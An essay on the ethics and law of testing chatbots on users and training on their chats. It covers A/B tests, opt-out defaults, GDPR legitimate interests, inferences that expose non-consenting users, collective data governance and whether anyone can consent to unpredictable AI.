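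### The conditions Meyer attaches

Meyer's defence covers fewer tests than the phrase "A/B illusion" suggests, because a test must meet three conditions. First, it must add no more than minimal risk to the risks that people already face as customers. Second, it must examine the effects of the company's own practices on the people those practices affect, so that those who bear the risk can also benefit. Third, fully informed consent must be impractical, for example because it would spoil the data. The casino test fails the second condition. The first condition takes the product's existing risks as given, which troubles supporters of clinical-trial protections.

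Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, also supports much of what a review board would provide, including advance review by people with less stake in the project and telling participants afterwards. Meyer thinks the company should respond to what it learns. If it keeps a practice that did badly, it may owe users the results, especially if the test was risky and they had not consented, so that they can decide whether to keep using the product.

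Companies should not adopt some practices at all, even as a test. Meyer's example is Facebook tuning its news feed to swing an election. Other innovations are likely enough to cause serious harm that companies should test them on small groups before release, as drug makers do. Meyer thinks this is probably true of some products that no rule currently requires companies to test this way. Meyer also thinks companies with digital products have less excuse for skipping early tests, because their tests are quick and cheap. A person could therefore accept the whole argument and still want phased trials for a chatbot that people rely on for medical advice.

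### Releasing early and learning from use

AI developers make a related argument about whole models. Under iterative deployment, a company releases a model early, watches how people use it, corrects what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next model. OpenAI argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that developers cannot foresee every problem from theory, and that "beyond laboratory experiments, we must test systems in the real world". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

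The argument depends on how AI improves. If models get better in small steps, the current one is a good guide to the next, and a mistake today does less harm than the same mistake with a more powerful model. If abilities jump, lessons from the current model may not apply to the next. OpenAI concedes that findings from earlier models are useful but not definitive. It also says that some future models may be too risky for general release, and that it might test these in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users.

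Several critics thought these limits were too weak. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the company seemed to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the approach works best with frequent releases and minor changes. Cursor's code editor fits that description much better than a major new chatbot. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

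In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now but thinks it works only if developers also use it to decide when to stop. Iterative deployment is also safer when the company keeps the model on its own servers, where it can switch the model off.

Meyer's argument only partly supports iterative deployment. A company that releases a model to everyone and watches for complaints has no comparison group, so it may be unable to tell whether the new model caused the complaints. This is close to the untested release that Meyer thinks people accept too easily. The argument supports developers who compare versions, measure harms and are prepared to withdraw the worse version.

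Developers can also learn about real use by replaying stored conversations through an unreleased model, as OpenAI does. They then have less need to experiment on live users, but they rely more on users' chats.

In 2026 developers still released models in order to learn from them, but they became more careful about who received them first. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed, and launched it publicly on July 9. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Partners who join a preview presumably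 know that the model is still being assessed, so a restricted first stage comes closer to consent than an ordinary A/B test does.

### A duty to contribute to learning

In a learning health care system, hospitals continually study the care they give and use the results to improve it. Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, argue that patients in such a system have an obligation to contribute, which is a stronger claim than that testing them is permissible. The framework also rejects the sharp line between research and practice that American regulators built on the Belmont Report, even though co-author Beauchamp drafted that report.

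Some critics think the line between research and routine practice protects patients from the wrong things. One hospital programme saved thousands of lives by preventing bloodstream infections from catheters, but concerns about research ethics oversight almost halted its expansion. Meanwhile, about 30,000 Americans a year were dying needlessly of such infections, and few people raised ethical objections.

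Patients' duty to contribute to medical knowledge has two grounds. First, everyone shares an interest in good care at a bearable cost, which no one can secure alone because the necessary knowledge has to come from nearly all patients. Second, patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients, and fairness requires them to help later patients in the same way. Paying for care does not fulfill this duty, because money cannot replace the information.

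A patient's duty to take part in learning activities depends on how much they would burden her or put her at risk. Patients should normally accept reviews of de-identified records if the work is likely to improve care and the data are secure. They have no duty to join a randomised trial of an experimental device, and researchers may enrol them only with express informed consent. For activities between these cases, Faden and colleagues ask whether a study limits choices that matter to the patient. How often a hospital repeats a simple laboratory test usually doesn't matter to her in this way. Hospitals should also tell patients, repeatedly and in several ways, that they learn from patient care, list current studies and report the results. They should seek consent whenever an activity might worsen care or add burdens.

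Part of this carries over to chatbots. A woman who asks for help with a letter gets a better draft because earlier users rated theirs, so it seems fair for her session to help later users. But the patient's duty is one of seven obligations in the framework, and the others fall mainly on clinicians, hospitals and the organisations that pay for care. They must give each patient the best care they can, avoid placing burdens on disadvantaged people and work to reduce unjust inequalities. A chatbot company that relied on the patient's duty alone would be expecting users to contribute without accepting obligations like the hospital's. It also keeps much of the benefit as profit, and the interest its users share is weaker than everyone's interest in health care.

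### Why training use fits the argument less well

Meyer's comparison works because a user outside the test must still get some version of the product, either the old one or an untested new one. Training use is different because the company can answer her question and leave the chat out of its training data, as OpenAI already does for people who opt out. The company therefore cannot say that it would have used her words one way or another.

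Product testing and training also use different data. A company can run an A/B test by counting clicks and ratings under coded identifiers, while training often uses the text itself, which may include what a user wrote about her mother's illness. Meyer separates the ethics of collecting data, which mainly concerns privacy, from the ethics of intervening in what people experience. In 2016 the note-taking service Evernote announced that a few employees would read randomly selected notes, stripped of names, to check its machine learning. Users objected even though they could have opted out, and Evernote quickly agreed to ask each user first.

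Meyer argues that a company may make the use of customers' data for quality improvement a condition of service, as long as the terms are not unconscionable. This is a claim about fair contracts, and it is strongest when the data improve the service the customer is using. But a chat about a family letter may instead help train a model that writes software for somebody else.

The duty to contribute justifies training on user data better than the A/B argument does, because patients' duty includes letting their old records be reviewed. A company could plausibly invoke this duty when it uses chats, with identifying details removed, to reduce bad medical advice from the same chatbot. Invoking it for general training would be harder, because the company cannot say in advance what a particular chat will improve. When a company trains on reactions to a live product within hours, as Cursor does, the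 A/B argument can justify showing a programmer one suggestion rather than another, but training on the programmer's response needs a separate justification.

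## The case for notice with a right to opt out

Training on what users write needs a different justification from running A/B tests, and most AI companies rely on notice and a right to opt out. They disclose the practice, exclude sensitive settings such as business accounts, and let everyone else turn training off. Defenders say this gives people who object an easy way to refuse and preserves the data that improves the product for everyone.

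### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's rules are a typical example. ChatGPT's settings include a training switch, which is on by default, and users can also opt out through an online privacy portal. They can keep a single conversation out of training by using a Temporary Chat. Codex, the company's programming tool, has a separate control for training on the full environments it works in, and changing the ChatGPT setting does not affect it.

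Opting out covers only new conversations. If the woman who wrote to her brother in March turns off training in June, OpenAI's promise not to train on her conversations does not cover the March letter.

OpenAI uses the opposite default for business customers. It does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models, unless the customer agrees. There is good reason to treat a law firm or a hospital this way, since it owes confidentiality to people who never dealt with OpenAI. But the woman's chat about her mother's illness may be as sensitive as what a hospital clerk types. The business default also shows that OpenAI can run a successful product on an opt-in basis when its customers can insist on it.

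### Why defenders prefer opt-out

Some users object to training and others are glad to help. If the notice is clear and the setting is easy to change, both groups can get what they want under either default. The default matters for people who have no settled view or never look at the setting, since their chats are used under opt-out but not under opt-in. Defenders of opt-out favor including these people because one more chat, with identifying details removed, poses little risk to its writer, while everyone benefits from the improvements. This argument resembles the one that hospital patients have a duty to let researchers review their old records, and it has the same limits.

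Defenders also argue that broad data makes models safer. If a fault turns up once in 100,000 conversations, the 1.3 million that OpenAI replayed to forecast a new model's misbehaviour should contain about 13 examples. A sample a tenth as large would usually contain only one or two, and about a quarter of the time it would contain none. Opt-in could therefore make rare faults much harder for a small company to find. A company with a billion users would be less affected, because it would still have ten million people to draw on if only 1% agreed.

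The stronger worry is that the people who opt in may not represent all users. Suppose that older people make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and that 2% of them opt in, compared with 10% of everyone else. Their share of the training data falls from 10% to about 2%. If users are instead included by default, and 30% of older people and 10% of the others opt out, older people's share falls only to about 8%. The opt-in data would contain few of the questions that older people ask, so a model trained on it might serve them worse. Benjamin Silverman warned of this kind of bias at the OHRP workshop.

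A company can partly correct for this. In the opt-in example, it could count each older person's chat five times, which restores the 10% share. That works only if the company knows who is older and if the few who agreed resemble those who did not. It could also pay people from underrepresented groups to contribute. Opt-in would therefore make fair training more expensive, but how much worse the models would be can only be determined empirically.

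### The European test, step by step

The most developed legal version of this position is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. One is consent. Another, in Article 6(1)(f), is the company's "legitimate interests", provided that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override them.

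National regulators had no common view on how this applied to AI, so in September 2024 the Irish regulator asked for guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit. The resulting *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) set out general criteria and left individual cases to the national regulators.

In the first step, the company must identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB cites developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible example, so a chatbot company should usually pass this step.

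The second step is necessity. Using the data must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it just as effectively. If the company could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data, the use is not necessary. Regulators also have to consider whether the amount of data is proportionate. They could ask why chats from volunteers would not be enough, and the company's best answer is the argument about representative data. The EDPB accepts that reducing bias can justify using personal data, but only if the company names that purpose specifically and cannot achieve it with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised text.

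The third step weighs the company's interest against the user's. Regulators look at how private the data are, how many people the practice affects, what could happen to them and whether they could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. A line in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation. It also matters whether the company uses the data only to tailor the service to the person who supplied them or to change it for all customers, as training does.

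If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add safeguards beyond those the law requires. The EDPB's examples include replacing names with fake ones, waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. An opt-out switch like OpenAI's therefore strengthens the company's legal case as well as giving users some control.

When a company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object. Anyone can flip the switch without a reason, but a person who objects must give grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling reasons that override hers. Unlike the switch, a successful objection stops the company from processing the data it already holds, so it could cover the March letter.

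Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids companies to process health information without an exception, such as explicit consent, even if they pass the three-step test. People often tell chatbots about their illnesses, and a company that trains on their chats by default cannot easily keep all of this information out.

### Meta's European users

Meta's effort to train AI on European users' data was the first large test of the approach. In June 2024 the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paused a plan to train on users' posts after the Irish regulator, which supervises it in the EU, raised concerns. Its 2025 plan covered adults' public posts and their exchanges with Meta's AI, but not private messages with friends and family, and users could object through a form. That May, the regulator said Meta had improved its notices, made the form easier to use and added measures to remove identifying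 details. It let the plan go ahead and asked Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked.

A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sought an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused on May 23, 2025. After a provisional examination, it found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that less intrusive means would not achieve it equally well, and that Meta's interests outweighed those of its users. The judges gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public and that users could make them private or object.

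The ruling supports the defenders' view that a company can lawfully train on its users' data without asking each of them. But it came in summary proceedings, and much of its reasoning applies poorly to chatbots. People who post publicly on Facebook expect strangers to read their posts, while a woman asking ChatGPT about her mother's care is unlikely to expect that.

### OpenAI in Italy

In March 2023 the Italian regulator, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT became unavailable there. The service returned after OpenAI addressed, among other things, users' right to refuse the use of their data for training, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*. The easy opt-out that defenders now cite is therefore partly a result of regulatory pressure.

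In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal ground for training its models before it began. It also found unclear privacy notices, missing age checks and a data breach that OpenAI had not reported to the Garante.

OpenAI challenged the decision, and on March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it for jurisdictional reasons. When a company has a single base in the EU, that country's regulator normally leads cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland. Having accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, the judge did not rule on the other nine, one of which concerned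 the legal basis for training. The first-instance judgment therefore does not decide whether OpenAI's early training was lawful.

### Changing the test

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to remove the uncertainty by proposing a new Article 88c on when companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The article is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A Council of the EU paper lists an unconditional right to object among the proposed safeguards.

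The Council, which represents the member governments, at first rejected the article in a compromise text of April 15, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Industry groups objected. The EAIF (2026) had argued in March that legal uncertainty was driving European companies to train their models outside the EU, with no benefit to the people whose data they used. In September, IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that the latest draft mentioned legitimate interests for AI only in a recital, an explanatory passage, which could lead countries to interpret the law differently.

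On October 21 the Council reversed itself and agreed on a negotiating position that includes the provision, now numbered 88bis. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent, though the balancing test would still apply. Sensitive data could appear in training sets only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers. This would help companies deal with health information in chats.

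Critics read the text differently. In *AI*, a statement from the Austrian privacy group noyb, founder Max Schrems called the text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the law would now assume that AI companies' interests prevail, and that the safeguards it mentions would apply anyway. Cornelißen's reading seems closer to how the provision works, because the ground the provision relies on already contains the balancing test. But noyb has a point about the practical effect, since a regulator would find it harder to rule against a use that the law names as an example of a legitimate interest.

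The Council's version also weakens the right to object. The Commission proposed an unconditional right, while the Council refers to the ordinary right in Article 21, under which a company can sometimes refuse an objection. If the Council's version became law, companies could still offer an unconditional opt-out to help them pass the balancing test, but they would not have to offer it to every user.

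None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament plans to settle its own in February 2027, after which the final negotiations can begin. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

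### American law and broken promises

American law generally does not require a company to name a legal ground before it uses its customers' data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so whether a use is legal depends largely on what the company has told people. In February 2024 the agency's staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms.

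The FTC had taken this position before. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum settled FTC charges that it had misled users about facial recognition, and agreed to delete the models it had built from their photos.

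This protects people from changes to the terms made without their knowledge. It does little for someone who signs up after the company has announced that it trains on chats, even if few people read the announcement. A company that changes its policy can reduce its legal risk by asking existing users to choose whether to allow training on their chats, as Anthropic did in 2025.

California also requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, under Section 3111 of its Civil Code. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users among its sources, acknowledges that some of the data may include personal information, and mentions the opt-out. It does not specify how much user data there is or which models were trained on it. The state's general privacy law lets people stop a business from selling or sharing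 their personal information, but gives them no general right to stop a company from training its own models on it. The accompanying regulations require a business to get consent for uses that its customers would not reasonably expect, which brings California somewhat closer to the European balancing test.

### Objecting is not consenting

The main objection to the opt-out approach is that a person who has not opted out has not agreed to anything. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, informed consent is an intentional act of authorisation, and leaving a default setting unchanged need not be an act at all. Someone who has never seen the setting has not authorised anything, even if she would have agreed when asked.

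Some defenders concede this but reply that consent was never the only lawful ground for using people's data. Banks screen payments for fraud without asking each customer, and few people think they should ask. The EDPB confirms that the GDPR does not rank its legal grounds, so legitimate interests are no less valid a ground than consent. Defenders can add that asking for consent too often makes it meaningless. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission gave "consent fatigue" from the many cookie banners Europeans see as a reason for reform.

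The reply is sound, but it changes what the company has to prove. A bank's fraud checks protect the customers whose payments it screens, whereas training on a family letter mostly serves the company and later users. The EU's highest court considered a similar claim in a 2023 case about Meta's collection of user data. It accepted that "product improvement" could be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could override users' interests, given the scale of the collection and that users could not reasonably expect it.

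The defence is therefore strongest for narrow uses that people would expect, such as checking de-identified chats for dangerous medical advice, and weakest for general training on intimate conversations. A company could leave the first kind of use on by default and ask before the second, or at least before training on chats that its software recognises as being about health. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to show that the use would be justified even for people who never knew the switch was there, and it cannot cite the number who left the switch on as evidence that they agreed.

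## The case that individual consent is not enough

If a user switches off training, the company cannot learn from her chats, but it can still learn about people like her from the chats of users who leave training on. Some critics therefore think the dispute between opt-in and opt-out addresses the wrong question. They argue that a community or a government should decide which uses and experiments are acceptable, because one person's decision about data rarely affects only that person. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further and claims that nobody can validly consent to an advanced AI system, because nobody can explain it or predict what it will do.

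### What 5% of users can reveal about the rest

The American retailer Target knew from its baby shower registry that some of its customers were pregnant. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes how analysts studied what those few customers had bought and then searched other customers' records for the same habits. This let Target identify women who were probably pregnant but had not told the company. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" because a few people who agree to disclose something in effect make the choice for everyone who resembles them.

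A chatbot company could do the same. Suppose it has a million users, 2% of whom have bipolar disorder, and 5% of users agree to let it study their chats alongside their medical histories. About 1,000 of these 50,000 volunteers would have the disorder. The company finds a pattern, perhaps long sessions before dawn and sudden business plans, in the chats of 60% of the volunteers with the disorder and 1% of those without it. It then looks for the pattern in the chats of the other 950,000 users, which it already has to process to answer them.

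About 19,000 of those users have the disorder, and the company flags 11,400 of them. It also flags 1% of the 931,000 who don't, or 9,310 people. A flagged user therefore has a 55% chance of having the disorder, up from 2% before the flag. The company has learned something intimate about 11,400 people who never disclosed it, and it is wrong about 9,310 others, who may also suffer from the label.

One person's refusal would not have protected any of them. From 1,000 volunteers with the disorder, the company can estimate the 60% figure to within about 3 percentage points. Data from all 20,000 people with the disorder would narrow the margin to less than 1 point, but the company hardly needs that precision. If nine in ten volunteers dropped out, the remaining 100 would still give a margin of about 10 points, and the low end of that range, 50%, is far above 1%. Barocas and Nissenbaum make the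 general point that the closer the consenting group comes to a representative sample, the less difference anyone else's refusal makes. An unrepresentative group would make the flags less accurate, but the company could still use them.

Removing names from the volunteers' data would not help either, since the company needs only the pattern. *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Kane, 2026) describes health studies that already use machine learning on phone location, call logs and screen time to predict mental health outcomes. Kane adds that someone who turns off location on a social media app may leave it on for a ride-hailing app, and that other companies can supply the missing data.

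Still, medicine relies on the same kind of inference. Studies of volunteers showed that smoking causes lung cancer, so a doctor can now estimate the risk of a smoker who never joined a study, and few people think the volunteers wronged him. The wrong, if any, therefore depends on how the company uses the inference. It could use the flag to suggest a crisis line or to sell luxury goods to people in a manic episode, and neither the volunteers' consent nor anyone else's refusal determines which. The example supports rules about how companies may use inferences better than it supports a universal veto over the research behind them. In European law, Article 9 of the GDPR already restricts the use of health information, and it plausibly covers a flag attached to an identifiable user.

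### Data as a relation between people

The law professor Daniel Solove calls the usual legal approach "privacy self-management", in which companies give notice and each person weighs the costs and benefits of agreeing. In a 2013 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Solove argued that even a well-informed person cannot do this well, because she deals with too many companies and because the harm often comes from combining pieces of data that each seemed harmless when she gave them. For example, a chatbot user would be unlikely to guess that the hour when she types, combined with other data, could suggest a diagnosis.

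Solove's argument concerns people's ability to look after themselves, but Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem would remain even if everyone managed their own data perfectly. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) distinguishes a user's vertical relation with the company that collects her data from her horizontal relations with other people who share her traits. In the bipolar example, the vertical relation may be sound, because the volunteers understood the study and agreed to it. The harm occurs through the horizontal relation and falls on people who resemble the volunteers. In *Socializing Data Value*, Viljoen (2021) argues that reformers who want to give people control over their data and reformers who want to get them paid for it both overlook that companies collect data to put people into "population-based relations with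 one another".

Nissenbaum's own theory of privacy, contextual integrity, offers a way to judge such uses without asking who agreed. On this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, which govern who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's manic episode but may not tell the patient's employer. When the woman writing to her brother types in her mother's symptoms, using them to draft the letter fits the norms, but passing them to an advertiser would break them. The norms about medical information also protect the mother, because they apply no matter who types it.

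Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives less guidance on training, because people have not agreed on what kind of setting a chatbot is. A user may treat it as a diary, a search engine or a doctor, and each has different norms. If companies train on chats for long enough, people may also come to expect it, and the norm would then follow the practice. Nissenbaum answers that a new flow of information must also serve the purposes of the setting, but someone then has to decide what chatbots are for.

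### Payment, unions and trusts

One proposal is to treat data as labour. People who write, rate and compare answers do work from which companies profit, so companies should pay them. This would answer a complaint about fairness, though the payments might be small. A company that shared $1 billion a year among a billion users would pay each of them a dollar. Payment would not help the 11,400 people in the example, because the company would be paying 5% of its users for information that exposes the other 95%, and a higher price would attract more volunteers. In *Why We Need a Democratic Approach to Data*, an episode of Tech Won't Save Us, Viljoen contrasts both payment and stronger individual rights with democratic control over which data companies collect and what they use them for.

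Users could also act together. In a data union, members bargain as a group and can threaten to withhold their data. In a data trust, trustees manage members' data and have a legal duty to act in their interests. Both reduce the burden that Solove describes, because a few experts can read the terms for thousands of people. Those experts might also negotiate a contract that forbids health flags.

But a data strike is weaker than a strike of workers. A factory needs most of its workers, while the chatbot company could learn its pattern from 100 people outside the union. Collective bargaining works better when the company needs something scarce, such as the skills of the signers who contributed to ASL Citizen, the sign-language dataset. General chatbot users have less leverage, unless most of them join.

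### Treating a new technology as a public experiment

If a law bound everyone, the company would have no outsiders to recruit. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has set out what public decisions of this kind should require.

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a known design is not. By this test, a model with new abilities would need special scrutiny, but a change that made a chatbot's answers slightly shorter would not. Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still change it but does not know its effects, and by the time the effects are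 clear, it may be too entrenched to change. He proposes introducing such technology gradually, watching its effects and remaining able to stop.

Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics and from codes such as the Declaration of Helsinki.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable means of learning about the risks first; monitor while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine society's resilience |
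| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the people involved; get approval from democratically legitimised bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be just | Protect vulnerable people or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse harm or, failing that, compensate for it |

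AI companies already meet some of these conditions in part. OpenAI replays old conversations through a model to learn about it by other means, and staged releases scale up gradually. It is harder to find a chatbot release with anything like approval by a democratically legitimised body, or one that gives users a say in how the test runs.

Van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by a public body, because he thinks a company often cannot get consent and sometimes should not need it. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if a company could ask them all, each person would have a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. Medical risks usually fall on the person who takes the drug, but a chemical plant that explodes harms its neighbours whether or not they agreed to live beside it. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger suggested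 that a representative group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel objects that if the group must be unanimous, each member has a veto, and if a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent.

Others have applied the idea to AI. *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (Green, 2023) begins with self-driving cars, which can hit bystanders who never signed a consent form. Some governments require companies to get permits before testing such cars on public roads. In November 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that humanity had become a guinea pig in a large experiment and called for public control, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*.

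A milder version is community consultation, in which developers discuss a project with the people it is likely to affect before and during the work. American regulators require it for some emergency research on patients who are too ill to consent. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), a study based on interviews with AI practitioners, found that practitioners could keep research participants and users informed but struggled to extend the same care to people less directly involved. One practitioner believed in individual consent for the use of data but could not obtain it because the datasets were too large. Consultation is easier for a developer than obtaining consent, since a few dozen people can speak for a group. But they may not represent the whole group, and the developer can go ahead regardless of what they say.

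### Dissenters, capture and the missing veto

Collective decisions can override the objections of people who lose the vote. Suppose a legislature lets chatbot companies flag signs of bipolar disorder because early help could save lives, and 2% of users have the disorder. The majority could outvote them even if they all objected. A ban would also override people, including users who would gladly accept an early warning. Van de Poel recognises the danger of a tyranny of the majority and relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and fairness to prevent it. But withdrawal only helps people who can stop using the chatbot, such as a user who can close her account, and not her brother, who receives a letter that the chatbot helped to write.

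Companies may also capture the body that is supposed to control them, because they have the technical knowledge and can afford to attend every meeting. The Council of the EU's reversal on AI training followed complaints from industry groups. The governments may have been persuaded rather than captured, but the reversal shows that a democratic decision on training data may not go the way users would choose.

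Even an uncorrupted committee cannot do everything that individual consent does. A user can refuse to let a company train on her messages without showing that her reasons are better than the company's, while a committee that refuses on her behalf can change its mind. This is a strong reason to add collective approval to individual consent instead of replacing it, and Barocas and Nissenbaum find a model for that in medicine. A review board first decides whether a study is worth its risks, and only then does the patient receive a consent form, so her signature is not her only protection. Similarly, a regulator could decide which uses of chats companies may propose, and each user could still refuse the permitted uses for her own chats. The regulator would also deal with inferences about her, which her refusal does not prevent.

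In *Disconsents*, the law professors Levinson and Pozen (2026) see the same difficulty across American law, from employment to criminal justice. They think that no liberal legal order could do without consent, but that reforming only the rules of consent will typically fail to protect vulnerable people. They add that lawmakers no longer presume a consensual deal is good for society when it imposes costs on people who did not agree to it. Most people in the bipolar example are in that position.

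### Can anyone consent to a system nobody can predict?

Yampolskiy, who teaches at the University of Louisville, would not be satisfied by a regulator's approval. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person can consent to an experiment only if she understands what she is agreeing to.
2. She can understand that only if someone can explain how the system works or predict what it will do.
3. Nobody can explain or predict an advanced AI system.
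4. So nobody can consent to an experiment with an advanced AI system.

If consent is absolutely essential, as the Nuremberg Code has it, then every such experiment is wrong.

Yampolskiy's technical work supports the third premise. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations they could give. In *Roman Yampolskiy*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says this is because a complete explanation of a large model would be as big as the model, too much for any person to take in, and a short one would leave things out. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a similar "transparency paradox" in privacy notices, which cannot be both simple and faithful to what the company does.

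Prediction is difficult because general systems can do so many things. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy contrasts them with a tool that schedules flights. Its developers can check that no flight leaves after the date the passenger needs to arrive, but nobody can write a similar list of checks for a system that does new physics.

The 2019 paper's conclusion covers only "some" decisions and explanations, so it is weaker than the third premise. People can also predict things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and patients could still consent to it, because doctors knew roughly what it did and how often it caused harm. OpenAI likewise forecast a new model's misbehaviour without needing to explain the model. But such forecasts cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers look for,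 in conversations like those people have already had. Yampolskiy's premise is therefore plausible for rare or new behaviour, but much less so for an ordinary request for help with a letter.

Early drug trials are a harder test for the first two premises. A phase 1 volunteer may be among the first people to take a drug, and nobody can tell her everything it will do. In 2006, six men in a London trial of an antibody called TGN1412 suffered organ failure after a first dose far below the level that had seemed safe in animals. Most people think a volunteer can consent to a phase 1 trial, provided that the researchers tell her how little they know. She understands that the risk is uncertain, and she knows the dose, the monitoring and her right to leave. Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial understanding, and a person can substantially understand that a risk is unknown.

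Van de Poel would reply that drug researchers usually know what kinds of harm are possible, even when they cannot say how likely each one is. The difference is real but one of degree, and the TGN1412 trial shows that it can be small.

The philosopher Etye Steinberg makes a more general reply in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024). Steinberg argues that an AI that changes over time leaves its users radically ignorant of what they are agreeing to, but that people in other settings give valid consent despite such ignorance. They can do so when institutions protect their autonomy well enough to make up for what they do not know. Phase 1 trials seem to fit this account, since a review board has examined the plan and doctors watch the volunteer closely. On this view, the consent of someone in a hidden A/B test is defective because it lacks such institutional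 protection, and a company could fix this without first making its model explainable.

A similar debate concerns training data. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that if developers cannot explain or predict a model's outputs, they cannot properly inform the people whose data trained it, and that the number of possible outputs makes full disclosure impossible. A user deciding about one chat probably needs only an idea of what kinds of thing might happen to her words, not a list of every output. In a companion essay of the same title, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, rejects the conclusion that consent is impossible and proposes replacing the single "I agree" with permissions that evolve with a model's capabilities. Asking again at each major change would narrow what a person has to foresee, but would mean many more requests.

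Yampolskiy's examples suggest that unpredictability alone does not make consent impossible. He points out that nobody has ever made a safe human being. An employee may steal data, and a spouse may cheat, yet people can validly agree to hire or marry each other. He argues that humans have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain any one of them, whereas a superintelligent system would be far stronger than all humans combined.

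That moves the argument away from what a person can understand. If a system could kill everyone, a user who fully understood and accepted the danger would still have no right to accept it for her neighbours. This is the same objection that applies to the flagged users, with much higher stakes. It has little force against today's ordinary chatbot updates, because most of their risks fall on the user and the people around her. Yampolskiy would keep narrow tools, even very powerful ones, and permanently ban general superintelligence. He wants the United States and China to put pressure on the leading laboratories to achieve this, so his remedy also depends on governments deciding for everyone, including people who would have taken the risk.

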